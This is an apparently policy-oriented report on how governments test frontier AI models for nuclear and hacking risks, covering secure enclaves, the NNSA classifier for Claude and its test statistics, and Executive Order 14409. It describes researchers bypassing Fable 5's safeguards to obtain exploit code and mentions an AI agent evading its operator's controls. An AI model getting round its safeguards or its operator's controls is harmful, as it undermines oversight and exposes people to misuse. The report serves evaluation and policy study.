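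The pilot showed that organisations with something to lose would agree to such a test. But the technical report gives no scores, so it doesn't show whether the hidden prompts produced a different verdict from an ordinary test. Trask and colleagues, who work for the organisations involved, also admit several weaknesses. Google could not remove all its private code from the software that ran the model, so some code was neither inspected nor on the approved list, which AVERI knew and accepted. Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly to check its hash, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

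These weaknesses matter more because, in the pilot, Google owned both the computer and the model and was also the party not supposed to see the questions. An enclave is meant to protect users from the company that owns the computer, on the assumption that this company and the chip maker won't conspire against them. A security agency would probably want to use a different cloud provider and do its own check of the attestation.

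Model size is another obstacle. The pilot used one graphics processor, while the largest models need many working together. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* concluded that the method needed to become much more efficient before it could handle leading models. Trask and colleagues put the loss of computing speed below 5% and regard legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck. Both can be right, since the 5% figure doesn't include the difficulty of linking many enclaves. The 2024 team warned that the timing of messages between linked processors could leak information about a model.

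The hardest issue for a classified review is whether officials would allow secret questions into a commercial data centre, however good the encryption. Isaac and colleagues suggest government and cybersecurity testing as future uses, but neither pilot involved classified material, and CAISI did not take part in the 2026 pilot. Until someone demonstrates the method with classified questions, a government facility is the better choice for questions about nuclear weapons design, and enclaves are more promising for sensitive but unclassified questions.

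| Method | Main risk to the developer | Main risk to the agency | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model in a government facility | Theft or misuse of the weights | A badly configured model that engineers cannot inspect | Secret questions and answers |
| Questions sent to the developer's system | Small, since it keeps the weights | Exposure of the questions and answers | Open or mildly sensitive tests |
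| Protected enclave | A flaw in the chip or its software | The same, plus code it cannot read | Private benchmarks, and perhaps classified ones later |

NIST also has an unclassified programme that lets researchers and developers measure models on data withheld from them, starting with image analysis (Bordoloi, 2026, *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*).

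### Removing safeguards for testing

Reviewers who test a model with its safeguards on learn how it treats an ordinary customer. They learn little about what a determined attacker could do after bypassing the safeguards, or what a thief could do with stolen weights. An easy first step is to switch off the classifiers, which leaves the model itself unchanged. The developer can also supply a version trained to refuse less, which usually gives a better measure of ability but is a different model from the one customers will use.

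Reviewers need two tests. The first measures what the model can do with as few safeguards as possible. If the model shows dangerous abilities, the second tests whether the release version's safeguards prevent their misuse.

Refusals in the test records are the clearest evidence that the first test has failed, especially if reviewers counted them as wrong answers. Vague or oddly incomplete replies are just as suspect. Reviewers can also check their elicitation by running an older, well-studied model through the same system. If it scores far below its published results, their prompts or tools are probably at fault, and reviewers have probably underestimated the new model too.

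A model without safeguards is also more dangerous, so its developer and the reviewers have to restrict who can use it and what it can connect to. In October 2026, NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation, including cases where an AI agent evades its operator's controls. The practices include shutting down undesired activity and confirming containment before the agents resume work, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

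### Staffing and the TRAINS Taskforce

CAISI cannot supply every kind of specialist itself, especially since it has a small budget and, as América TeVé reported, has lost staff. Its main way of borrowing them is the TRAINS Taskforce, which the US AI Safety Institute set up on 20 November 2024 and chaired. The other founding members came from four departments:

- Defense, with the NSA and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office among its representatives
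- Energy, together with ten national laboratories
- Homeland Security, and within it CISA
- Health and Human Services, through the National Institutes of Health

The members agreed to share specialists and equipment, develop tests and carry out joint risk assessments. By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies, according to NIST, which did not name the newcomers.

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), one of the ten laboratories, sent Jessica Baweja, an applied research psychologist who leads a group on AI literacy, and Nathan Hodas, who leads its generative AI work. In a PNNL article (2024), Baweja described the taskforce as a chance for AI safety experts to evaluate models before deployment. Their knowledge of AI and its users complements the expertise of the weapons specialists at other members.

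It is hard to tell how much testing the taskforce has done. NIST says evaluators across government regularly give feedback through it, but in its announcements NIST doesn't credit the taskforce with a finished evaluation of any named model. Taskforce members may have worked on some of CAISI's 40 evaluations or produced classified results, but outsiders cannot tell whether the taskforce improved a test or only gave people a place to discuss it.

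The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, by Mingyan Liu, recommends another source of staff for the cyber reviews under Executive Order 14409: federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. But they do depend on the government, and Liu accepts that an extra assessor would add time and cost.

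If no AI engineer with a security clearance has examined the model's failed answers, that is a warning sign at this step, regardless of who employs the reviewers.

### The test period

The June 2026 order allows the government up to 30 days of access to a covered frontier model, but CAISI's announcements give no minimum period. A fixed period helps a company plan its launch and discourages officials from delaying it indefinitely. Access throughout development lets reviewers prepare their tools before the final version arrives.

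The time available determines what evidence reviewers can collect. They can run a large set of written questions within days. But the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, in which novices attempted biology tasks with and without AI help, took eight weeks, too long to repeat within 30 days. Reviewers would have to run it on an earlier version of the model or after release.

Rushed reviewers tend to ask each question only once, skip a second attempt with better tools, and leave dangerous answers unchecked by a specialist. If the developer replaces the model halfway through, the reviewers may also end up with only partial results for each version. They should then report the review as incomplete instead of treating the lack of a dangerous finding as reassurance.

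### Feedback to the developer

A developer learns most from the full record of a test, including the questions and the answers that worried the reviewers. An agency that wants to protect its questions may give only a summary, or only a warning that the model performed too well in some field. Either may contain too little detail for an engineer to find the fault. The agency could also brief a few of the developer's employees who hold security clearances, but they would have to direct repairs without telling their colleagues everything they know.

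The clearest public result of CAISI's agreements came from feedback that engineers could use directly. According to NIST, CAISI and its British counterpart identified security problems in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, and both companies then published accounts of the improvements they had made. This shows that testing can change a product when the developer learns what is wrong, but not that a classified warning would work as well.

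Engineers who receive only a vague warning may block a whole subject, which frustrates legitimate users and may still miss the dangerous requests. They also can't confirm that a fix works if they have never seen the failure. The agency should therefore test the repaired model, using some questions it has withheld from the developer, so that the developer can't pass by blocking only the examples it has received.

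## Turning classified findings into a working safeguard: the nuclear classifier for Claude

The best-documented attempt to turn a classified review into something engineers can use is a program that looks for signs of nuclear weapons development in conversations with Claude. Anthropic built this classifier with the NNSA and the Department of Energy's national laboratories, and announced it in August 2025. Anthropic reported 96% accuracy in preliminary testing, but that figure is a poor guide to how well the classifier works in practice. The NNSA could not show the company its secret findings, so it had to give the engineers something else to work from.

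### A year of tests

NNSA staff began with Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. The formal partnership dates from that February, so the two sides probably spent the time in between preparing. Amazon Web Services, already an Anthropic partner, helped prepare Claude for government use. Axios reported that Anthropic believed nobody had put a leading AI model into a top secret environment before.

The tests were a form of red-teaming, or adversarial testing. The pilot later covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, and ran until February 2025. In October 2024 President Joe Biden called on the Energy Department and other agencies to test AI safety in classified settings. Axios doubted at the time that such partnerships would survive the change of president, but this one did. In August 2025 Anthropic described the evaluations as continuing but did not name the later models.

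Anthropic relied on the NNSA for all its evidence about Claude's nuclear and radiological capabilities. In the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, its report on the models and how they were tested, Anthropic wrote that it ran no evaluations of its own in these areas and did not publish the NNSA's results. To protect secret information, the NNSA gave the company "only high-level metrics and guidance".

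The biology chapter of the same system card describes an open evaluation in much more detail. Anthropic asked small groups of people to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only basic internet resources scored 25% on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4, without its safeguards, scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic had decided beforehand that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 would add significant risk. It judged the result too close to rule out the need for stronger protection. Outside specialists can object that groups of eight to ten people are too small, or that 2.8 is the wrong limit. They can't challenge the nuclear evaluation in the same way, because that section is a single paragraph without a score, a threshold or a conclusion.

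### The list of risk indicators

After about a year of testing, the NNSA and Anthropic started work on safeguards. The NNSA drew on its tests to write a list of risk indicators, which help to distinguish conversations about developing nuclear weapons from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Neither side has published the list. According to Anthropic's fuller technical account, the NNSA wrote it at a classification level that allowed the company's team to receive it, but Anthropic did not specify the level. Its policy and safeguards teams used the list to build part of a commercial service, which suggests that staff without clearances could read it.

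Such a list can be less secret than the findings behind it because a classifier can flag a dangerous question without the information needed to judge the answer. Bank clerks similarly learn the warning signs of money laundering without reading the police files on any particular gang.

A very detailed list of indicators would reveal which steps weapons specialists consider most important, so the NNSA had a reason to keep the indicators general. But a classifier built from general indicators may flag students and journalists, or miss a question whose importance only a specialist would see. The NNSA made this compromise in private, and outsiders can't tell how much accuracy it gave up. If a warning sign was missing from the list, Anthropic's engineers could not know whether the NNSA had overlooked it or found it too sensitive to share.

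The list is also narrower than the partnership. The NNSA assesses Claude for both nuclear and radiological risks, but Anthropic describes the indicators and the classifier only in connection with nuclear weapons. It is unclear whether either covers radiological weapons, where Gupta and colleagues later found the clearest uplift from a different model.

### Building and checking the classifier

Anthropic compares the classifier to the spam filter in an email program, except that it sorts conversations. The company and the NNSA developed it in a cycle:

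1. The NNSA gave Anthropic example prompts as well as the list of indicators.
2. Anthropic used the examples to generate hundreds of synthetic prompts, which are prompts made up for the test. Some were concerning and others harmless.
3. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA.
4. The NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the labels the prompts should have had.
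5. Anthropic revised the classifier in response and repeated the process.

FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that Anthropic created more than 300 synthetic prompts. A company spokesperson said this was to protect users' privacy. The synthetic prompts also let the NNSA give feedback without handing over its own test records. Anthropic found this exchange between a security agency and a private company harder to arrange than the technical work.

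The clearances mattered most in the fourth step. A cleared reviewer might see that a prompt which looks like coursework to an engineer is about a sensitive step, or that an alarming prompt is about material in standard textbooks. The number of labels the NNSA corrected would be a good measure of what its expertise added. Anthropic could hardly have built the classifier alone if the NNSA changed one label in five, but a professor of nuclear engineering might have checked the labels just as well if it changed none. Anthropic has not published this number, though doing so would reveal nothing about weapons.

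The design of the test could also have inflated the classifier's scores. Anthropic revised the classifier after each round and did not state whether the final scores came from new prompts. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that the company used the synthetic prompts both to train the classifier and to test it. If the same prompts served both purposes, the classifier may have done better on them than it would on unfamiliar ones. The NNSA could have prevented this by holding back some prompts until the end.

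New synthetic prompts, like the old ones, couldn't show whether people actually seeking nuclear weapons ask the kinds of question the NNSA expected. Anthropic built the classifier from the NNSA's indicators and generated the test from the NNSA's examples, so the test can show only whether the classifier learned what the NNSA had in mind.

### The published figures

In the preliminary test, the classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts about nuclear weapons and labeled the other 5.2% harmless. It flagged none of the harmless prompts. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct, which Anthropic rounded to 96% in the announcement. Axios first reported the missed prompts as harmless conversations that the classifier had labeled harmful, and later corrected its story.

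Anthropic did not publish how many prompts of each kind it used, but the published percentages imply a rough split. Since there were no false positives, every error was a missed harmful prompt. These misses were 3.8% of all prompts and 5.2% of the harmful ones, so about 73% of the prompts were harmful (3.8 divided by 5.2). For example, a test with 231 harmful prompts, of which the classifier missed 12, and 85 harmless ones would produce exactly the published percentages. Other totals would also fit, but if Anthropic used only slightly more than 300 prompts, only 80 to 90 of them were harmless.

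Eighty-five harmless conversations are a small sample for a claim about false positives. Anthropic suggested that the classifier "would not flag legitimate educational, medical, or research discussions as concerning", but a classifier that wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a hundred would have a good chance of flagging none of the 85.

Statisticians interpret a perfect score by asking how high the true error rate could be before that score became surprising. Suppose a classifier makes no mistakes on 150 harmless prompts. If its true false-positive rate were 2%, the chance of that result would be 0.98^150, or about 5%, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 2%. Dividing three by the number of prompts gives approximately the same bound. With 85 harmless prompts, the bound rises to about 3.5%. The true rate may be far lower, but a test of this size can't show that.

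The detection rate is also uncertain. If the classifier missed 12 of 231 harmful prompts, its true miss rate plausibly lies between about 3% and 9%. That range is too narrow for real use because it assumes the prompts were a random sample of dangerous conversations, and they were not.

### False alarms among a million conversations

A false-positive rate of 2% sounds low until the classifier has to search through a large number of harmless conversations. Take another illustration, in which Claude's users hold a million conversations and ten of them are concerning. None of these numbers comes from Anthropic. If the classifier detects 95% of concerning conversations, it will catch nine or ten. The number of false alarms depends almost entirely on the false-positive rate:

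| False-positive rate | False alarms | True alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | About 1,000 | 9 or 10 | About 1 in 100 |
| 2% | About 20,000 | 9 or 10 | About 1 in 2,100 |
| 3.5% | About 35,000 | 9 or 10 | About 1 in 3,700 |

A small team could read 1,000 alarms, but with 20,000 they would probably start to skim and could easily dismiss one of the ten conversations that mattered. All three versions of the classifier would have the same detection rate, and Anthropic's test was too small to reliably distinguish the first from the second. To put the upper bound on the false positive rate at 0.1%, the company would need to test about 3,000 harmless prompts without a single false positive.

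The headline accuracy is even less informative about how the classifier would perform in actual use, because it depends on the share of prompts that are harmful. In this example, where harmful conversations are extremely rare, a program that called every conversation harmless would be right about 99.999% of the time and would catch nobody. The same program would score only about 27% on Anthropic's test, where most of the prompts were harmful.

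The example is too pessimistic in applying the same false-positive rate to every conversation, including requests for recipes and spreadsheet help. The harmless prompts in Anthropic's test were probably about nuclear subjects, which are much easier to confuse with weapons work. Suppose instead that only one conversation in a thousand touches on anything nuclear and that the classifier never flags the rest. A 2% rate would then give about 20 false alarms, and about one alarm in three would be true. The published test results are therefore consistent with either a trivial or an unmanageable burden on reviewers.

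Anthropic could settle the matter by publishing the share of live alarms that were justified, without describing any indicators.

### Results on real conversations

At the time of the announcement, Anthropic was already running the classifier on some of Claude's traffic and described it as an experimental addition to its safeguards. It reported that the classifier performed well on this traffic, though real conversations were "more complex and surprising" than the synthetic ones. It supported this with two examples and no counts.

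The first was a failure that Anthropic's other tools corrected. Events in the Middle East had brought nuclear weapons into the news, and the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about those events. Anthropic then ran these conversations through hierarchical summarisation, which reviews several flagged conversations together. With the extra context, it correctly identified them as harmless.

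The episode shows that the classifier's perfect record in testing did not last in use, and that false alarms can arrive in bursts. One news story can send thousands of people to Claude with similar questions, and an average false-positive rate would hide this. A second step is a sensible remedy. In the illustration above, if it correctly dismissed 99% of 1,000 false alarms, people would have about ten left to read. But it can also dismiss a real threat, particularly one that resembles many conversations about the news. If the classifier catches 95% of concerning conversations and the second step keeps 90% of those, the two together catch only about 86%. Anthropic has published a detection rate for the classifier but not for the combination.

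In the second example, the classifier successfully flagged deliberately concerning prompts from Anthropic red-teamers who did not know it was running. This is in some ways better evidence than the synthetic test, because the red-teamers were not writing prompts to suit the classifier. But they were still employees who set out to ask alarming questions, and someone trying to build a weapon would have a reason to be less obvious. Anthropic did not report catching such a person.

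Anthropic also did not explain who decides whether an alarm on a real conversation is justified. The NNSA checked the labels on synthetic prompts. Anthropic has to protect its users' data, and it wrote that "we" determined that the flagged conversations about the news were harmless. Those conversations were easy to judge. A technical one would be harder, and a reviewer without a clearance might dismiss it because they lack the knowledge that Anthropic needed from the NNSA. The company could send difficult cases to cleared specialists, but it has not described any such arrangement. It also has not said whether, after an alarm, Claude stops answering, a person reads the conversation, or the company informs the authorities.

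### What the NNSA concluded about Claude

The biggest gap in the public record is the result of the review. Neither Anthropic nor the NNSA has disclosed whether Claude could give meaningful help to someone trying to build a bomb, whether newer models were more dangerous than older ones, or what level of ability would have worried the testers.

Anthropic's later actions do not show how serious the NNSA's findings were. The company might have built the classifier as a precaution, before it was needed, and it could have kept releasing models even if the findings were alarming, because the NNSA has no power to stop a release. The existence of the list does not prove that the tests uncovered much either. Weapons specialists know a good deal about suspicious behaviour from decades of work on the spread of nuclear weapons, and they could have written some sort of list without ever using Claude.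 Anthropic says the red-teaming informed the list, which is credible, but outsiders cannot tell how much it contributed.

### Two doubts about the project

It may not make sense to look for nuclear secrets in a model that presumably never learned from secret documents, since Claude can't repeat a classified report it has never seen. If the NNSA's testers found no secrets in its answers, they may only have confirmed what people already knew about its training data.

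The objection addresses only the danger of leaked documents. A model that has read only public sources may still work out which accounts are correct, and it may get better at this with each version. Anthropic gave a similar reason for the project, saying that it wants to keep checking whether models can provide dangerous technical knowledge as they become more capable. So the tests were worth running even on a model trained entirely on public text. The objection does weaken any claim that a clean result in 2024 tells us much about the models of 2026.

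The other doubt is whether private companies should handle this sort of information. Anthropic had commercial reasons to be close to the government. In the week before it disclosed the NNSA tests, it launched a partnership with Amazon Web Services and the software company Palantir to offer Claude to American intelligence agencies. A company can also lose information to hackers or a disloyal employee.

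The arrangement with the NNSA reduces much of this concern by limiting what Anthropic received. As far as the company has disclosed, it received summary results, general guidance, example prompts and a list written for sharing, but not the secret test records. Developers who were told nothing would have to guess what a dangerous nuclear conversation looks like. Still, the list and the trained classifier should be protected, since either could give a thief some idea of what the specialists worry about. A classifier is harder to keep track of than a paper document because it has to run wherever the company processes its customers' conversations.

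### Whether other developers have adopted the method

Anthropic promised to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose other founders, according to Axios, were Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The company hoped any developer could use the partnership as a blueprint, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool.

There is little public sign that other companies have adopted the method. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security*, a summary of workshops held in 2025 with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, does not mention the NNSA's classifier or any member's use of it. It lists classifiers that flag keywords as only one of several possible safeguards, and finds substantial uncertainty about which measures are needed and which of them industry should provide. Other companies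 may have adopted the method privately, since developers don't have to announce how they monitor users.

"Easily" also seems optimistic. The software is the simple part, but a second company would also need the NNSA to share the indicators and check a new set of results. Anthropic found its relationship with the NNSA the hardest part of the work. Developers that publish their models' weights face a further obstacle because they can't monitor conversations on other people's computers.

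The forum's experts regard access to suitable nuclear material, rather than knowledge, as an attacker's main obstacle, which is also a reason to put other safeguards first. The workshops therefore dealt with the theft of material and the sabotage of civilian nuclear sites, partly because people could discuss these without classified information about weapons. The experts worried that AI could help an attacker piece together public information about a site or deceive its staff. Such a conversation might contain nothing about weapon design, so the classifier could miss it if the NNSA's indicators cover only weapons development. A classifier that another developer built by the same method would have the same gap.

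The forum's view weakens the case for treating the classifier as a complete safeguard against nuclear misuse. The classifier is still worth running, because monitoring is a small burden compared with the harm it might prevent.

### The dispute of 2026

The partnership ran into trouble for reasons unrelated to its results. In early 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's technology within six months, after the company refused to drop its limits on military uses of Claude. An NNSA spokesperson responded that the Energy Department was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology" (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). The Pentagon also labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and an appeals court upheld the label that September (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

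It is unclear whether the nuclear work continued after the order. The order was aimed at agencies that used Claude, and testing a model for dangers is different from relying on it. But the NNSA's testers had to run Claude on a government system, which an official could reasonably have counted as use. CAISI's separate partnership with Anthropic was continuing in May 2026, so the government had not ended all testing of the company's models, but this doesn't show what the Energy Department decided.

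The classifier could outlast the partnership, because Anthropic already has the indicators and runs the classifier on its own systems. Without the NNSA, however, nobody with the necessary clearance would update the indicators or check the labels after a revision. Losing the partnership would do more harm to the measurement of new models. In May 2025 Anthropic ran no nuclear evaluations of its own, so unless it has since found a replacement, it would still be monitoring for dangerous questions but would not know how well its latest model could answer them.

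## Setting a secret threshold: the NSA's test for hacking capability

The NNSA tested Claude under an agreement with one company. Under Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, any developer can choose to take part in classified testing. A model that the test finds good enough at hacking is officially labelled a "covered frontier model". The order doesn't define how good that is, because the threshold is secret.

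### What section 3 of the order provides

Section 3 of the text published by the White House gave three officials 60 days to build the classified benchmark and design a voluntary framework for developers. The officials were the Treasury Secretary, the Secretary of War (the Trump administration's title for the defence secretary) acting through the NSA director, and the Secretary of Homeland Security acting through the head of CISA. They had to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser and the director of NIST, but did not need their agreement.

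CAISI's testers, who work under NIST, therefore have only an advisory role in designing the benchmark and no guaranteed role in applying it. When making a determination, the NSA director must consult the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the head of CISA and, as appropriate, other defence officials. The order does not require consultation with the Commerce Department.

The wording leaves some doubt about whether the director sets the threshold, designates models, or does both, because the phrase "such a determination" follows a passage that mentions both. Rosen and O’Brien, in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, read it to mean that the director decides which models qualify. Liu, in a Federation of American Scientists article, reads it as covering the threshold as well, and objects to one official holding both powers.

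The framework lets developers ask the government whether a model under development is covered, give it access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with it to choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early. The 30 days come before the release to those partners, which may be weeks before the public launch. News reports often describe the period as 30 days "before release" without saying which release.

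The early access is meant to help defenders. Section 2 of the order directs CISA to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. A partner could use a powerful model to find and fix flaws in its own systems before attackers have a similar one.

Section 3 ends by stating that it cannot be read to authorise a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for a new model. This gives developers limited protection, because it applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws. Section 5 also states that the order creates no right enforceable in court against the government, so a developer that disputed its label would need another legal basis to sue.

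### One model's path through the procedure

Suppose an American developer is training a model called Heron. It plans to give Heron to 40 security companies on 1 March 2027 and to sell it to the public from 1 April.

1. *First contact.* The developer can ask whether Heron will be covered while it is still training the model. The order doesn't name an office to contact or a stage of training at which to do so. It also doesn't explain what happens to a model that the developer intends to keep for its own use, which has no release date to count back from. O'Brien wants the NSA to consider such models, since companies usually use their strongest systems internally first.

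2. *The test.* The order provides for access to covered models, but Heron isn't covered until the NSA has assessed it. The text doesn't explain how the testers get hold of Heron before then, or whether the time they spend counts towards the 30 days. It is also unclear whether they test Heron with its safeguards on or off, which could decide the result.

3. *The designation.* The NSA director decides that Heron is covered. The order sets no deadline for this decision, no standard of evidence and no appeal. The government shares its assessments "as appropriate", which could mean a detailed report or a one-word answer. Nor does the order explain whether the label lapses once ordinary models catch up with Heron, or whether further training calls for a new test.

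4. *Government access.* The developer agrees to hand over Heron on 30 January, 30 days before its partners are due to receive it. Thirty days is the maximum, and the order sets no minimum. It requires suitable protection for the developer's secrets and limits on how the government uses the model, but leaves the details to the framework.

5. *The findings.* The testers discover an easy way around Heron's safeguards. The order doesn't oblige them to describe it to the developer, or oblige the developer to fix it. Theo Bearman, a researcher quoted by Rosen and O'Brien, wants the framework to set clear expectations about this.

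6. *Trusted partners.* Officials object to six of the 40 companies and suggest ten others. The order has the two sides "collaborate", but it gives no criteria for choosing partners and doesn't name anyone to settle a disagreement. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that the choice could have significant effects on competition.

7. *Public release.* The partners receive Heron on 1 March. The order has nothing on how long they should have it to themselves. If officials want the developer to delay the April launch, section 3 gives them no power to insist.

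The unpublished framework may answer many of these questions for companies that have seen it. Other developers have only the order.

### The framework since August

The officials met their deadline of 1 August. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), and the White House went through the final version with companies on 4 August. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House planned to give details only to participants.

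The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The official is legally correct because the order doesn't require publication, but that isn't a security reason for withholding the procedure.

Secrecy is hardest on companies that have not been briefed. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that these firms would have to decide whether to join a programme they could not read about. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported critics' fear that the government was quietly deciding who would get a head start. Small developers can presumably ask for a briefing, but large ones already employ staff to deal with the White House.

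Defense One reported that the White House also told major developers in August that the programme would not include open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. This is a serious gap because the developer of an open-weight model can't recall copies that people have downloaded, while a company that runs its model on its own computers can add a safeguard after launch or switch the model off. Early access would therefore be at least as useful to defenders for an open-weight model as for any other. The NSA can still test such a model once it is public, but by then attackers can download it too.

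The White House has not publicly explained the exclusion. Foreign developers of open-weight models might refuse to show unreleased work to an American spy agency, a problem Ropes & Gray raises for non-American developers in general. That is a reason to expect low participation, but American developers of open-weight models could still have been invited.

Little is known about who participates. In August, the NSA's deputy director spoke of wanting access to all models and described many conversations with developers. He did not name the developers or disclose whether any had handed over an unreleased model. Defense One concluded that his remarks did not show that the programme was fully operating.

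A separate national security directive in June told intelligence and defence agencies to get the most advanced models to their staff without delay. The NSA was already trying out Anthropic's Mythos, both to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well it could find weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, according to New York Times reporting that Defense One cited. The terms on which the NSA may use a model during the 30 days therefore matter to developers, but they are in the unpublished framework.

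Anthropic has made the firmest public commitment. In June it promised designated government partners expanded early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It also promised staff to help with testing. The promise came before the framework was finished, so it doesn't prove that Anthropic later joined. As of early December 2026, neither the NSA nor any developer was publicly known to have identified a model as covered. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* describes a 3 December meeting between officials and six companies about a separate voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors.

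### Two releases the government interrupted

In June 2026, before the framework existed, the government twice limited access to leading models. The legal basis was very different in the two cases:

| | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| What the government did | Ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals | Asked OpenAI to start with a small group of customers |
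| Who acted | Commerce Department | The administration, reportedly after two White House offices raised concerns |
| Authority | Export controls | None; it was a request |
| Duration | 12 to 30 June, with public access back on 1 July | 26 June to 9 July |
| How it ended | The department withdrew the controls | OpenAI launched the model publicly |

The Anthropic case began with a report by Amazon researchers, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). They had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days. It has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations for defensive work.

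The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and did not explain the security concern in detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The directive covered foreigners both in the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as a "deemed export". Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it suspended access for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the directive the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

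The Amazon technique probably did not make Fable 5 unusually dangerous. Anthropic gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including several older ones, and all eight produced the same demonstration. If that is right, the technique gave an attacker almost no added capability. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and the government has not published the evidence behind its order. Officials may have known something about the technique, or who was using it, that Anthropic didn't.

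Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but raises more false alarms during ordinary programming. On 26 June the government approved access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the remaining controls four days later, citing a new evaluation of "diversion risks", meaning the risk that a product reaches the wrong people. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his letter. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on protocols for future models. Lutnick kept the option of restoring the controls if Anthropic broke those promises or circumstances changed.

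The government issued no order in OpenAI's case. The company showed the government its plans and GPT-5.6's abilities before the launch, and announced that it was starting with a few trusted partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told staff that the administration would approve customers one by one, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*. About 20 organisations took part, according to the newsletter article *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*.

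When the limits ended, a White House official denied having cleared the model and told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted". OpenAI also called its limits voluntary, as Fortune (2026) reported, and legally they were. But OpenAI had just watched the government force its main rival to withdraw two products, and it had good reason to think that refusing would hurt the company. It complied with the request but objected that such a process should not become "the long-term default", according to DW.

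It makes more sense to treat both cases as separate from the framework, as Fortune and Sobhan do. There is no sign that the NSA director designated any of these models. The Commerce Department acted against Anthropic under its own powers, and section 3 of the order gives the department only a consulting role. Some critics still treat both cases as early uses of the framework. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes them as part of a period in which the process operated informally.

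The NSA's benchmark would not have settled the Anthropic dispute, because it measures how well a model can hack and the two sides disagreed about how serious a flaw in the safeguards was. Nobody doubted that the model behind Fable 5 was good at hacking. Anthropic has since begun drafting a public scale for the severity of such flaws with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a bypass by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack then takes and how easily people could discover the bypass. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first measure.

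### Whether a voluntary review can stop a release

On paper, a developer can decline to hand over its model, or hand it over, ignore the findings and release it the next day. But the June cases show that the government has other ways to get what it wants, and the order leaves them in place.

The government's main way to pressure companies into the officially optional review is the threat of export controls. The threat works best against a company like Anthropic or OpenAI, which runs its model on servers it controls and has customers all over the world. Such a company can obey an order within hours but would lose a lot of money by doing so, which gives it a strong reason to cooperate. Ropes & Gray also expects that if most developers take part, those that stay out may face informal pressure or damage to their reputations. De Mooy adds that companies could advertise that their models had completed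 the review, though completing it wouldn't prove that a model was safe.

Cooperation doesn't guarantee that a release will go ahead. Before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic worked with the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers to attack its safeguards, for thousands of hours in total. The Commerce Department still intervened three days after the launch. A developer may reasonably wonder what it gains from early testing if the result doesn't bind the rest of the government.

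The review can delay releases by large American companies, but it isn't a dependable safeguard. It has the least influence over developers that don't need the government's goodwill, and it doesn't cover open-weight models. Officials who use export controls to fill the gap must be willing to cut off legitimate users, as happened in June, when an order aimed at foreigners also cut off Americans.

Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a law with a transparent and fair process. Such a law would have to settle most of the questions the order leaves open, including how long officials can hold a model and what a developer can do if it disagrees.

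### The case for a secret benchmark

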